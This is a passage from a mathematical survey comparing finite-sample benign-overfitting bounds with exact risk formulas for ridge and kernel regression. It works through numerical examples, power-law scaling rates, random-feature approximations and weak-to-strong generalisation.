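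With s₁ = 1, overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k\*/n and n/R_k\* all tend to zero. These conditions are hard to satisfy with a single infinite sequence of eigenvalues, because the eigenvalues must fall slowly and still have a finite sum. Bartlett and colleagues find that they are much easier to satisfy when the number of features is finite and grows faster than n. For example, suppose the eigenvalues decay exponentially, and independent noise of variance v in each of the p features adds v to every eigenvalue. Overfitting is then benign if and only if p/n tends to infinity and pv/n tends to zero, but not exponentially fast in n. If pv/n fell exponentially, the number of directions with eigenvalues well above the tail would be proportional to n.

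The signal term in this theorem is often far too large. Tsigler and Bartlett replaced it with a sharper one and extended the bounds to ridge regression. In the convention used here (their λ is n times larger), let ηₖ = λ + Tₖ/n, and let βᵢ be the coefficient along the i-th eigenvector. For a suitable k, they bound the two parts of the risk by a constant times

- bias: ηₖ²(β₁²/s₁ + … + βₖ²/sₖ) + (sₖ₊₁βₖ₊₁² + sₖ₊₂βₖ₊₂² + …);
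- variance: σ²[k/n + (sₖ₊₁² + sₖ₊₂² + …)/(nηₖ²)].

The signal in the tail adds to the bias because the fit recovers almost none of it. On the first k directions, the fit behaves like ridge regression with penalty ηₖ, to which the tail contributes Tₖ/n. In one illustration, they fit 60 noisy samples of cos(3x) with 2000 cosine features. With equal weights on all the features, the interpolator predicts almost zero away from the training points. If instead the m-th cosine has weight 1/m, the low frequencies capture the signal and the high frequencies absorb the noise.

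### One problem worked both ways

Take n = 1000, ten eigenvalues equal to 1 and a million equal to 0.0001, with no ridge penalty.

For the exact formula, the effective ridge κ must satisfy df1 = n:

10/(1 + κ) + 100/(0.0001 + κ) = 1000.

The solution is κ = 0.1008. The ten strong directions contribute 8.25 to df2 and the million weak ones contribute 0.98, so df2 = 9.23. The variance is σ²df2/(n − df2) = 0.0093σ².

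For the bounds, rₖ is at most 110 when k is below 10, and r₁₀ = R₁₀ = 1,000,000, so k\* = 10 if the unknown constant b is at most 1000. The noise term is an unspecified constant times (10/1000 + 1000/1,000,000)σ² = 0.011σ².

The table also compares the biases for a signal of variance 1 that lies entirely in the strong directions or entirely in the weak ones. The entries in the last two columns must still be multiplied by unspecified constants.

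| | Exact formula | Bartlett and colleagues | Tsigler and Bartlett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, divided by σ² | 0.0093 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Bias, strong directions | 0.0085 | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| Bias, weak directions | 1.007 | 3,300 | 1 |

A direct argument supports the exact value of the variance. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the weak features' contribution to XXᵀ has eigenvalues between about 94 and 106, so it acts almost like a ridge penalty of 100/n = 0.1 on the ten strong features. With 100 samples per strong feature, textbook theory applies and gives a variance of 0.0083σ². Noise fitted by the weak features adds 0.0010σ².

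### An implicit κ and an explicit tail

Part of the difference between the two theories is only in how they express the effective ridge. The exact formula defines κ as the solution of an equation, while the bounds use ηₖ, which anyone can read off the eigenvalues. Tsigler and Bartlett show that the two are close when k is small compared with n and rₖ is large compared with n. Their argument gives, for λ = 0 and any k below n,

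Tₖ/n − sₖ₊₁ ≤ κ ≤ (Tₖ/n)/(1 − k/n).

The upper limit on κ comes from bounding each of the first k directions' contributions to df1 by 1 and each later contribution by sᵢ/κ. The lower limit comes from dropping the first k contributions and replacing the denominator sᵢ + κ with sₖ₊₁ + κ in the rest. In the worked example with k = 10, κ must lie between 0.0999 and 0.1010.

They also rewrite their bounds in a form even closer to the exact formula. Up to constants, the variance is (σ²/n) times the sum of sᵢ²/(sᵢ + ηₖ)², which is the exact variance with ηₖ in place of κ and without the division by 1 − df2/n. In the example, this gives 0.0093σ², the same as the exact formula to two digits. The simpler expression gives 0.011σ² because each strong direction contributes 1 instead of 1/1.1² = 0.83.

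Tsigler and Bartlett call this agreement quite surprising, since the two theories assume such different regimes. But the agreement has limits. With uncorrelated features and γ = 1.1, the inequalities at k = 0 show only that κ is between 0.1 and 1.1. The true value is 0.1, and the variance depends strongly on κ.

### A limit needs a sequence of problems

A finite-sample bound applies to a single problem with a given n and Σ, while a limit is defined for a sequence of problems. An analyst with one data set therefore has to choose a sequence to place it in. For n = 1000 and p = 50, the choice makes little difference. Holding p fixed gives 0.050σ² and holding p/n fixed gives 0.053σ², while the exact average for Gaussian features is 0.0527σ².

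In the worked example, two sequences that both contain the original problem have limiting variances that differ by a factor of about nine. In both, n grows with p/n fixed at about 1000. If the number of strong directions grows in proportion to n, the variance stays at 0.0093σ². If the number stays at ten, the strong directions become a vanishing fraction of the total, and the variance tends to 0.0010σ², the same limit it would have without them.

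Cheng and Montanari note that most statisticians think of the data distribution as fixed while n increases. With the distribution fixed, the formula gives a variance of 0.0061σ² at n = 3000 and 0.11σ² at n = 100,000, and the variance becomes infinite when n reaches p. Overfitting that looks benign at n = 1000 is therefore harmful at n = 100,000.

We can avoid choosing a sequence by evaluating the exact formula at the actual n and eigenvalues, as in the worked example. The formula is then an approximation, and how useful it is depends on how large its error is.

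### Errors that add and errors that multiply

Hastie and colleagues' error bounds, of order n^(−1/7) for the interpolator and about n^(−1/2) for ridge regression, are additive, so they don't shrink when the risk does. In the worked example, the predicted variance is 0.0093σ². Even if σ² and the constant C in front of n^(−1/7) were both 1, the interpolator's bound would be forty times the predicted variance. Bringing n^(−1/7) below 0.0093 would require n to exceed 10¹⁴, while about 12,000 samples would be enough at the n^(−1/2) rate.

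The constant C also depends on M, which limits how extreme the problem can be. Hastie and colleagues require p/n to lie between 1/M and M and to differ from 1 by at least 1/M. For the interpolator, the eigenvalues of Σ must also lie between 1/M and M. In the worked example, M must be at least 10,000. Benign overfitting requires p/n to grow without limit, so no fixed M covers a sequence of problems in which it occurs.

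A multiplicative error guarantee instead bounds the true risk between 1 − Δ and 1 + Δ times the predicted risk, however small the predicted risk is.

### Unknown constants on both sides

Neither theory gives a numerical guarantee at n = 1000, because the theorems on both sides contain unspecified constants. The exact formula still gives a definite prediction, because the unknown constant affects only the bound on its error. In the benign-overfitting results, the constant c scales the bounds on the variance itself. If c were 100, the lower bound and the upper bound's noise term, without its log(1/δ) factor, would place the variance in the worked example between 0.0001σ² and 1.1σ².

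Because the constants b and c are unknown, the bounds cannot give the exact risk curve or show double descent. For uncorrelated features, rₖ = p − k, so k\* is zero if γ is at least b. The bounds then give the variance as σ²/γ up to a constant, while the exact value is σ²/(γ − 1). If γ is below b, the theorem gives only a lower bound of σ²/c on the expected risk.

Tsigler and Bartlett conclude that the two approaches are suited to different questions. If all eigenvalues are within a constant factor of each other and p is proportional to n, their theory shows that the risk is bounded below by a constant but can't distinguish between constants. The proportional theory gives those constants. The bounds are designed to determine when the risk can be smaller than any constant.

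It is possible to make the constants explicit by bounding the exact formula instead of the risk itself. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, take this approach. They define the cost of overfitting as the interpolator's expected squared error on a new label, including noise, divided by that of the best ridge fit with λ ≥ 0. According to the exact formula, this cost is never more than

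E₀ = 1/(1 − df2/n), with df2 evaluated at λ = 0.

The proof starts from the exact formula, in which the total error is 1/(1 − df2/n) times the sum of σ² and the uncorrected bias κ²βᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²β. That sum is smallest at λ = 0, where κ is smallest, and the factor multiplying it is at least 1. So the error at any penalty is at least the sum at λ = 0, which is the interpolator's error divided by E₀.

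The ratio of the interpolator's total error to that of tuned ridge regression is at most E₀, which doesn't depend on β. The ratio equals E₀ when the labels are pure noise. For uncorrelated features with γ = 2, E₀ is 2, but the ratio is only 4.50/4.11 = 1.09 when r² = 5 and σ² = 1. In the worked example, E₀ is 1.0093, so tuning the penalty can reduce the total error by less than 1% for any target, even if the signal lies in the weak directions, where neither the interpolator nor tuned ridge regression learns much.

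Zhou and colleagues then bound E₀ by the effective ranks. For every k below n,

E₀ ≤ (1 − k/n)⁻²(1 − n/Rₖ)⁻¹,

as long as Rₖ exceeds n. They also prove a lower bound with explicit constants. Since the variance is (E₀ − 1)σ², the two bounds place it between 0.0082σ² and 0.0213σ² in the worked example, where the exact formula gives 0.0093σ². As n grows, E₀ tends to 1 if and only if k/n and n/Rₖ tend to zero, where k is now the first index with k + rₖ ≥ n. These conditions have the same form as the two noise conditions of Bartlett and colleagues.

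All of this assumes that the exact formula is correct. Zhou and colleagues treat it as an equality, assuming that the features are Gaussian or have the same expected risk as Gaussian ones. Their inequalities become guarantees about real risks only when combined with a separate theorem on the formula's accuracy.

### Different assumptions about data and signals

Bartlett and colleagues assume that the features are linear mixtures of independent sub-Gaussian components, which is similar to what the standard theorems for the exact formulas assume. Tsigler and Bartlett don't need independence. For the upper bounds, they mainly require that the tail's contribution to XXᵀ, plus the penalty, has eigenvalues within a constant factor of one another. For sub-Gaussian data, this requires a large effective rank, and the squared length of every training input's tail part must not be far below average.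 They show that features with heavier tails can also meet the requirement if somewhat more than four moments exist.

The bounds therefore still hold under some departures from the standard model that change the exact risk. For example, all the features of a sample might share a random scale. If the features are otherwise standard normal and the squared scale is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the interpolator's variance is 4/3 of its usual value. The upper bound still holds because its constant is large enough to cover the difference. But if half of the inputs had a scale of zero, the tail's contribution to XXᵀ would have zero eigenvalues, and the upper bound would fail.

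The two theories also treat the signal differently. Tsigler and Bartlett's upper bound on the bias holds for every signal β. Their matching lower bound holds only on average over random signs of the coefficients of β, and it assumes that reordering the whitened features doesn't change their distribution. Their lower bound on the variance requires independent features. The upper and lower bounds therefore match only when the assumptions of both hold. The exact formula gives the bias for a particular β, but its proofs often restrict β.

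If the analyst chooses the interpolator by a different norm, even whether overfitting is benign can depend on the feature distribution. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can differ greatly in this respect, for example when the interpolator minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients.

### Multiplicative approximations without a fixed p/n

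The multiplicative approximations of Cheng and Montanari close much of the gap between the two theories. The number of features doesn't appear in their error terms, and Σ may have eigenvalues arbitrarily close to zero.

When p is proportional to n and the penalty is positive, the formulas have a relative error of about 1/n for the variance and 1/√n for the bias, apart from slowly growing factors. The error is smaller for the variance because the variance is a sum over all the eigenvalues of a random matrix, and correlations among these eigenvalues make such sums fluctuate unusually little. The 1/√n rate, which Hastie and colleagues had informally described as the best possible, turned out to be the best possible only for the bias.

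Once the exact formula is known to be accurate, bounds of the earlier kind follow by simple algebra. Let k be the number of eigenvalues that are at least κ. For these, sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ) lies between 1/2 and 1. For the others, it lies between sᵢ/(2κ) and sᵢ/κ. Squaring and adding shows that df2 is at most

k + (sₖ₊₁² + sₖ₊₂² + …)/κ²

and at least a quarter of it. Divided by n, this is the variance bound of Tsigler and Bartlett with κ in place of ηₖ. The same inequalities turn the uncorrected bias into their bias bound, again within a factor of four. The only other factor is 1/(1 − df2/n), which is close to 1 whenever overfitting is benign.

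The version of the bound that Cheng and Montanari state replaces κ with the eigenvalues next to it. This loosens the bound slightly if the eigenvalues fall gradually, but greatly if they drop suddenly. In the worked example, where they drop from 1 to 0.0001, the stated bound on the variance is about 1000σ², whereas keeping κ gives 0.011σ².

The approximation theorems require quadratic forms in the features to concentrate, as before, and also require the sum β₁²/s₁ + β₂²/s₂ + … to be finite. When Σ has infinitely many eigenvalues, the second condition excludes signals with too much weight in weak directions. Cheng and Montanari believe that this condition only reflects their method of proof, but their error bound for the bias is useless without it.

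The theorems also limit how long the tail can be. For gradually falling eigenvalues and a moderate penalty, the largest of the effective ranks r₀, …, rₙ₋₁ can be at most about n^(4/3) for the variance result and n^(7/6) for the bias result. At n = 1000, these limits are about 10,000 and 3,200. The largest effective rank in the worked example is a million, so even these theorems don't guarantee the value 0.0093σ², although the direct argument supports it.

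Exact interpolation, where the penalty is zero, is the hardest case. The theorem for p > n then requires a lower bound on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the sample covariance. When p/n is bounded and stays away from 1, Cheng and Montanari prove such a bound and obtain relative errors of order n^(−1/14) for the variance and n^(−1/28) for the bias. These powers are 0.61 and 0.78 at n = 1000, though Cheng and Montanari don't expect the exponents to be optimal. For infinitely many features with eigenvalues that decrease gradually, they prove the variance formula for the interpolator, but their error term for the bias can be larger than the bias itself. Simulations with Gaussian features suggest that both formulas remain accurate in these cases.

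### Extending the approximation to kernels

Kernel regression is a main reason to want a theory with infinitely many features, and it often violates the concentration assumption. On a sphere, for instance, the features of most nonlinear kernels include high-degree polynomials of the input, which have heavy tails. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) proves that the exact formula approximates the test error for a more general class of kernels, again with explicit rates at finite n. It also drops the restriction on the signal, so the target can be any finite-variance function that the kernel's features can represent.

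Their proof combines the two theories. As in the benign-overfitting bounds, they split the features into a leading group and a tail, and they measure the tail by its effective rank. Only the leading features have to satisfy a concentration condition. They assume the tail's contribution to the kernel matrix is close to a fixed diagonal matrix. They then use methods from Cheng and Montanari to derive the exact formula instead of a bound with an unknown constant. They verify the assumptions for concentrated features and for kernels on the sphere that depend on the inner product of two inputs.

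Misiakiewicz and Saeed also tested the formula on images of handwritten digits, using three standard kernels, no penalty and up to 20,000 training images. They estimated the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from a sample of 25,000 images, and the predicted curves closely matched the average errors over 50 random training sets. An analyst without such a large sample can use generalised cross-validation instead. Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that, under the same assumptions, this method accurately estimates the test error across a range of penalties, including zero.

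### Bounds based on the length of the coefficients

Another type of finite-sample bound depends on the fitted coefficient vector only through its length. It applies to every linear function whose coefficient vector has length at most B, and typically bounds the error by an expression that scales as B²Tr(Σ)/n. The exact theory also predicts this length, so it shows when such a bound can work. In the formula of Hastie and colleagues, the noise contributes σ²/κ(0) to the squared length of the minimum-norm interpolator, where κ(0) is the effective ridge at zero penalty.

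In the worked example, this contribution is 9.9σ². Since Tr(Σ)/n is 0.11, the norm-based expression is about 1.1σ², close to the true squared error of 1.009σ² on a new label when there is no signal. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) derives guarantees of this type for benign overfitting. It bounds the interpolator's norm using effective ranks. For the Euclidean norm, the noise part of the bound is about σ√(n/Tₖ), which is 3.16σ in the example, compared with an exact value of 3.15σ.

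When overfitting is not benign, the interpolator's coefficient vector can be so long that norm-based bounds far exceed the exact risk. For example, with eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, n = 1000 and labels that are pure noise, κ(0) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the vector's squared length is about 400,000σ². The norm-based expression is then about 670σ², while the exact risk is about σ².

Fits that only nearly interpolate have the same problem. In this example, a ridge penalty of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ gives a training error of σ²/3, and the risk is also σ²/3. The squared length of the coefficient vector is still about 34,000σ², so the norm-based expression is about 56σ². Ridge regression finds the shortest coefficient vector for the training error it reaches, so any linear model that fits these labels as closely must have coefficients at least as long. For this covariance, the required squared length grows like n²,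 so norm-based bounds become looser as the sample grows, while the exact risk stays near σ²/3.

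## Power-law spectra: how fast the predicted error falls with data and features

The eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9, … in the last example follow a power law, and the eigenvalues of some real data sets do too, at least roughly. For such spectra, the exact formula reduces to simple rates that show whether the risk falls as n grows and how fast.

### Two exponents

Let the number of features be infinite, as in kernel regression, and let the eigenvalues of Σ and the signal variance along its eigenvectors be

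s_k = k^(−α) and s_kβ_k² = k^(−1−2αρ).

The capacity exponent α > 1 measures how quickly the variance of the features decays, and the source exponent ρ > 0 measures how strongly the signal concentrates in the high-variance directions. Most papers write ρ as r, but here r is the length of β. The signal variance beyond the first k directions is about k^(−2αρ)/(2αρ). β has finite length only if ρ > 1/2.

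The running example below has α = 2 and ρ = 3/4, so s_k = 1/k² and β_k = 1/k. The signal variance is 1.08.

### From the effective ridge to the rates

The degrees of freedom are df1 = Σ 1/(1 + κk^α), summed over k. For small κ, the sum is close to an integral, and substituting x = κ^(1/α)k gives

df1 ≈ Cκ^(−1/α), with C = ∫₀^∞ dx/(1 + x^α) = (π/α)/sin(π/α).

The minimum-norm interpolator has df1 = n, so its effective ridge is κ(0) ≈ (C/n)^α, a fixed multiple of the n-th eigenvalue. For α = 2, κ(0) is about 2.47/n².

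Integration by parts shows that df2 ≈ (1 − 1/α)df1. For the interpolator, df2/n is then 1 − 1/α and the variance is (α − 1)σ² at every sample size, so overfitting is not benign. Cheng and Montanari prove the corresponding result for penalties proportional to n^(−α), which lower the variance only by a constant factor. They also treat the boundary case α = 1, where the eigenvalues need an extra logarithmic factor to have a finite sum. With s_k = 1/(k(1 + log k)²) and a very small penalty, the variance is about σ²/log n. Overfitting is then benign, but going from a thousand samples to a million only halves the variance.

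The bias of the interpolator is α times the sum of k^(−1−2αρ)κ²/(s_k + κ)². Directions well beyond the n-th contribute nearly all their signal variance, about n^(−2αρ) in total. In the strong directions, the fit misses a fraction κ/s_k of each coefficient, which adds about κ²Σβ_k²/s_k. If ρ > 1, this sum is finite and the contribution is of order n^(−2α). The bias therefore falls as n^(−2α·min(ρ,1)), and closer alignment of the signal, with ρ above 1, doesn't improve the rate.

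In the running example β_k² equals s_k, which makes the general formula unusually simple:

R = (σ² + nκ²)·df2/(n − df2).

For the interpolator, this is close to σ² + 6.1/n³.

### A fast rate, then a slow one

Classical theory of kernel regression, notably a 2007 paper by Caponnetto and De Vito, gave slower rates than newer calculations from statistical physics. In *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) found that label noise explains the difference, rather than a contrast between worst-case and typical-case results, as had been suggested. The classical papers assumed noisy labels and a tuned penalty, while the newer ones assumed no noise. On a single noisy problem, both rates can appear one after the other as the amount of data grows.

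The table shows this for the running example. The last column uses the best λ ≥ 0 at each n.

| Samples n | Interpolator, σ² = 0 | Interpolator, σ² = 10⁻⁴ | Tuned ridge, σ² = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 20 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 6.1 × 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

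With few samples, the bias is much larger than the noise variance, and the risk falls about as fast as it would without noise. The bias and noise variance are equal at n ≈ 40. Beyond that, the interpolator's risk stays at σ², while the tuned risk keeps falling, but more slowly. In general, this change occurs at a sample size of order σ^(−1/(α·min(ρ,1))). If the noise is weak enough, no realistic data set is large enough to reach the slower rate.

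To find the slower rate, suppose that λ = n^(−ℓ). If ℓ > α, the penalty is too small to matter. If ℓ < α, κ is close to λ, and the two parts of the risk scale as

bias n^(−2ℓ·min(ρ,1)) and variance σ²n^(ℓ/α − 1).

A larger ℓ lowers the bias but raises the variance. The two exponents are equal at ℓ = α/(1 + 2α·min(ρ,1)), and the risk then falls as

n^(−2α·min(ρ,1)/(1 + 2α·min(ρ,1))).

This is the classical rate, and for ρ ≤ 1 no method has a better worst-case rate. In the example, the exponent is 3/4. Minimising the formula for R gives κ ≈ σ/√(3n) and a risk of about 1.38(σ²/n)^(3/4).

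A penalty that shrinks too fast delays the effect of the noise but does not remove it. With λ = 1/n in the example, the risk falls as n^(−3/2) until n is about 10,000 and as n^(−1/2) afterwards. If ℓ is at or below its best value, the bias always dominates and the rate does not change.

Cui and colleagues restrict λ to positive values, but they report that allowing negative values did not change the rates in numerical experiments. The rate also stays the same in the example without noise, where the best penalty under the formula is about −0.55/n². This penalty lowers the risk by 41% but leaves it proportional to 1/n³.

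Their derivation sends the number of features to infinity before n, a step that the theorems available in 2021 did not fully justify. The dimension-free approximations from the previous section now justify it in many cases. Using the rates also requires knowing ρ, and real data rarely follow an exact power law. Cui and colleagues estimated α and ρ from the kernel matrix and labels of three data sets, added artificial noise to the labels, and compared the predicted slopes with measured learning curves. For distinguishing even from odd handwritten digits with a polynomial kernel, they found α = 1.2 and ρ = 0.15. The predicted exponents are then 0.36 without noise and 0.26 with it, so ten times as much data divides the error by 2.3 and 1.8 respectively.

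The predicted slopes agreed well with the curves. For images of clothing fitted without a penalty, a single curve showed both the fast decay and the plateau. With a tuned penalty, the evidence for two rates is weaker because the exponents are small and hard to tell apart. For data on superconducting materials, the two exponents are 0.25 and 0.20, and Cui and colleagues could not clearly tell which one applied.

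### How many random features are enough

Approximating a kernel with too few random features adds error. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, prove a formula for the risk with n samples and p features. Their two equations for the effective ridge simplify to

λ = κ(1 − df1/n)(1 − df1/p).

Samples and features enter in the same way, and without a penalty df1 equals the smaller of n and p. Let K = κ^(−1/α) be roughly the number of directions the fit learns. Its order of magnitude is the smallest of n, p and λ^(−1/α). Up to constants, the risk is the sum of

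- σ²K/n, from label noise;
- K^(−2α·min(ρ,1)), from the signal the fit misses;
- K^(1−2α·min(ρ,1/2))/p, from the random choice of features.

In the running example, these terms are σ²K/n, 1/K³ and 1/(Kp). The first two balance at K = n^(1/4), which gives the rate n^(−3/4) of tuned kernel regression. The third is then no larger than the other two if p is at least of order √n, so far fewer features than samples are enough to match the full kernel's rate.

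For general exponents, the minimum number of features is of order

n^(1 − α·min(2ρ,1)/(1 + 2α·min(ρ,1))).

Rudi and Rosasco showed in 2017 that n^((α−1+2ρ)/(1+2αρ)) features suffice when ρ is between 1/2 and 1, but they did not show whether fewer would be enough. In the example, their exponent is 5/8 instead of 1/2, which for a million samples means about 5,600 features instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

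The constants matter somewhat. For n = 1,000,000 and σ² = 1, with the best penalty in each case, the full formula gives these risks.

| Random features p | Risk | Relative to the full kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 11 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.07 |
| infinitely many | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

If ρ < 1/2, the minimum number of features is of the same order as K. With that many features, making the penalty arbitrarily small does not change the rate, because the limited number of features already regularises the fit.

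The approximation theorem of Defilippis and colleagues covers the best penalty, but not penalties far below n^(−α). It also assumes the usual concentration of quadratic forms in the features. In their simulations, including one on clothing images, the formula was also accurate outside these conditions.

### Comparison with empirical scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the error of large language models falls as a power law in the number of training samples, the number of parameters and the amount of computation. Increasing only one of these eventually stops reducing the error. The random-feature formula has the same form for data and parameters. In the noise-free example, the error falls as 1/n³ with unlimited features and as 1/p² with unlimited data. With p fixed, adding data reduces the error until the number of features limits the fit, and then the error levels off.

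Some earlier solvable models of scaling laws used random linear features and coefficients with no preferred direction. In these models, 2αρ = α − 1, so the noise-free error falls with exponent α − 1 in both n and p. A separate source exponent allows the exponents for n and p to differ.

These models assume power laws in the spectrum and the signal, so they explain how those lead to a power law in the error, but not where the assumed ones come from. The exponents depend on the features, which stay fixed during training, whereas a network that learns better features could change the exponents. Ridge regression also has no training time, so its risk formulas don't directly show how error depends on computation. Other work studies that dependence by analyzing stochastic gradient descent on the same linear models, and Defilippis and colleagues show that some of the resulting rates match their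 own for particular choices of λ.

### Students that outperform their teachers

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a student model trained only on a weaker teacher's predictions outperforms that teacher. Experiments in 2023, in which a GPT-2 model supervised a GPT-4 model, prompted much of the theory. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, ask whether the student's error can also fall at a faster rate than the teacher's. The teacher fits n labelled samples, and the student fits the teacher's predictions on fresh inputs. Both use ridge regression on random features. The exponents α and ρ describe the problem as before.

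A student's error can't fall at a faster rate than that of a teacher with the best penalty and enough features. The student can improve on a badly tuned teacher, but only if it learns fewer directions, so that its K is of smaller order.

The simplest case is a teacher whose error comes mainly from label noise. A student with unlimited inputs and features multiplies the teacher's coefficient along v_k by s_k/(s_k + λ_s), where λ_s is the student's penalty. This removes most of the noise that the teacher fitted in the weak directions. In the running example with n = 10,000 and σ² = 10⁻⁴, an interpolating teacher has a risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. According to the formula of Wu and colleagues, the best student has a risk of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, not far above the 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ of a tuned teacher. As n grows, the interpolating teacher's risk stays at σ², while the student's falls as n^(−3/4), the best possible rate.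 The student is "stronger" only in that it predicts better, since it is more heavily regularised than the teacher.

A student can also improve the rate when bias dominates the teacher's error, even with clean labels. This requires ρ > 1/2, a teacher with too few features, and a student with more. In the running example, suppose the teacher has n^0.3 features, about 63 for a million samples, and almost no penalty. Its risk falls as n^(−0.6). The risk of a student with n features, n inputs and a penalty of order n^(−1/2) falls as n^(−3/4). The teacher's random features cause errors that are largest in the weaker directions, and the student's penalty suppresses these errors.

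These rates are exact for the deterministic formula. The theorem connecting that formula to the student's actual risk has an additive error, which can exceed the risk when the risk is small. The theorem covers some of the cases in which the student improves the rate. Wu and colleagues conjecture a version with multiplicative error for a broad class of problems, and their simulations with 20,000 input dimensions closely match the formula.

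The penalty matters for this result because Ildiz and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on a teacher's labels does not improve the exponent in ridgeless linear regression. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that a ridgeless student can still have a lower risk than its ridgeless teacher, provided the number of teacher-labelled inputs is in the right range. With too few inputs the student learns too little of the signal, and with too many it can reproduce the teacher's noise. For power-law covariances, the favourable range can be one interval, two separate intervals or every number below p, depending on the noise and on how fast the eigenvalues decay.

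### Networks that learn their features

The theory of scaling laws is much less complete for networks that learn features. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses two kinds of network that reduce to known estimation problems. Both have uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, so only the target follows a power law.

The first is a diagonal network, which predicts Σ aᵢwᵢxᵢ up to scaling and trains both a and w with a penalty on their squares. Only the products θᵢ = aᵢwᵢ affect the predictions. For a given θᵢ, the smallest value of aᵢ² + wᵢ² is 2|θᵢ|, so the squared penalty on the weights becomes an absolute-value penalty on θ. Training is then equivalent to the lasso, which sets small coefficients to zero and keeps the large ones. The second is a wide two-layer network with a quadratic activation, where training amounts to estimating a d ×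 d matrix with a penalty on the sum of its singular values.

Let the target's coefficients, or the eigenvalues of its matrix, decay as i^(−a) with a > 1/2. Let m be n for the diagonal network and n/d for the quadratic one. With noisy labels and the best penalty, both networks have a risk of order

m^(−1 + 1/(2a)) for m between 1 and d^(2a),

up to logarithmic factors in the diagonal case. Beyond d^(2a), the risk falls as d/m. For a = 1, the first rate is m^(−1/2). If the penalty is too small, the risk instead rises as m approaches d, peaks there and falls again, as in double descent.

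Ridge regression can't achieve the first rate. With uncorrelated inputs and n = d/10, it recovers on average at most a tenth of each coefficient, however quickly the coefficients decay. The diagonal network does better because it learns from the data which coefficients are large. Similarly, the quadratic network starts to learn once n is well above d, while random features and their kernels need n of order d² to learn quadratic functions.

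The rates for both networks depend on a conjecture about the equations that describe approximate message passing, the algorithm introduced with the replica method. Those equations are proved when n/d (or n/d² for the quadratic network) and the penalty stay fixed as the dimension grows. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues assume that they hold with a small relative error when n, d and λ scale differently. Physicists made the same assumption for ridge regression before the multiplicative theorems confirmed it in many cases. Simulations with d between 100 and 800 agree with the predicted curves, and the first rate for the diagonal network matches a known bound for the lasso. The conjectured rates for the quadratic network have less independent support. The analysis describes only the global minimum of the training objective, so it doesn't predict how fast the error falls during training.
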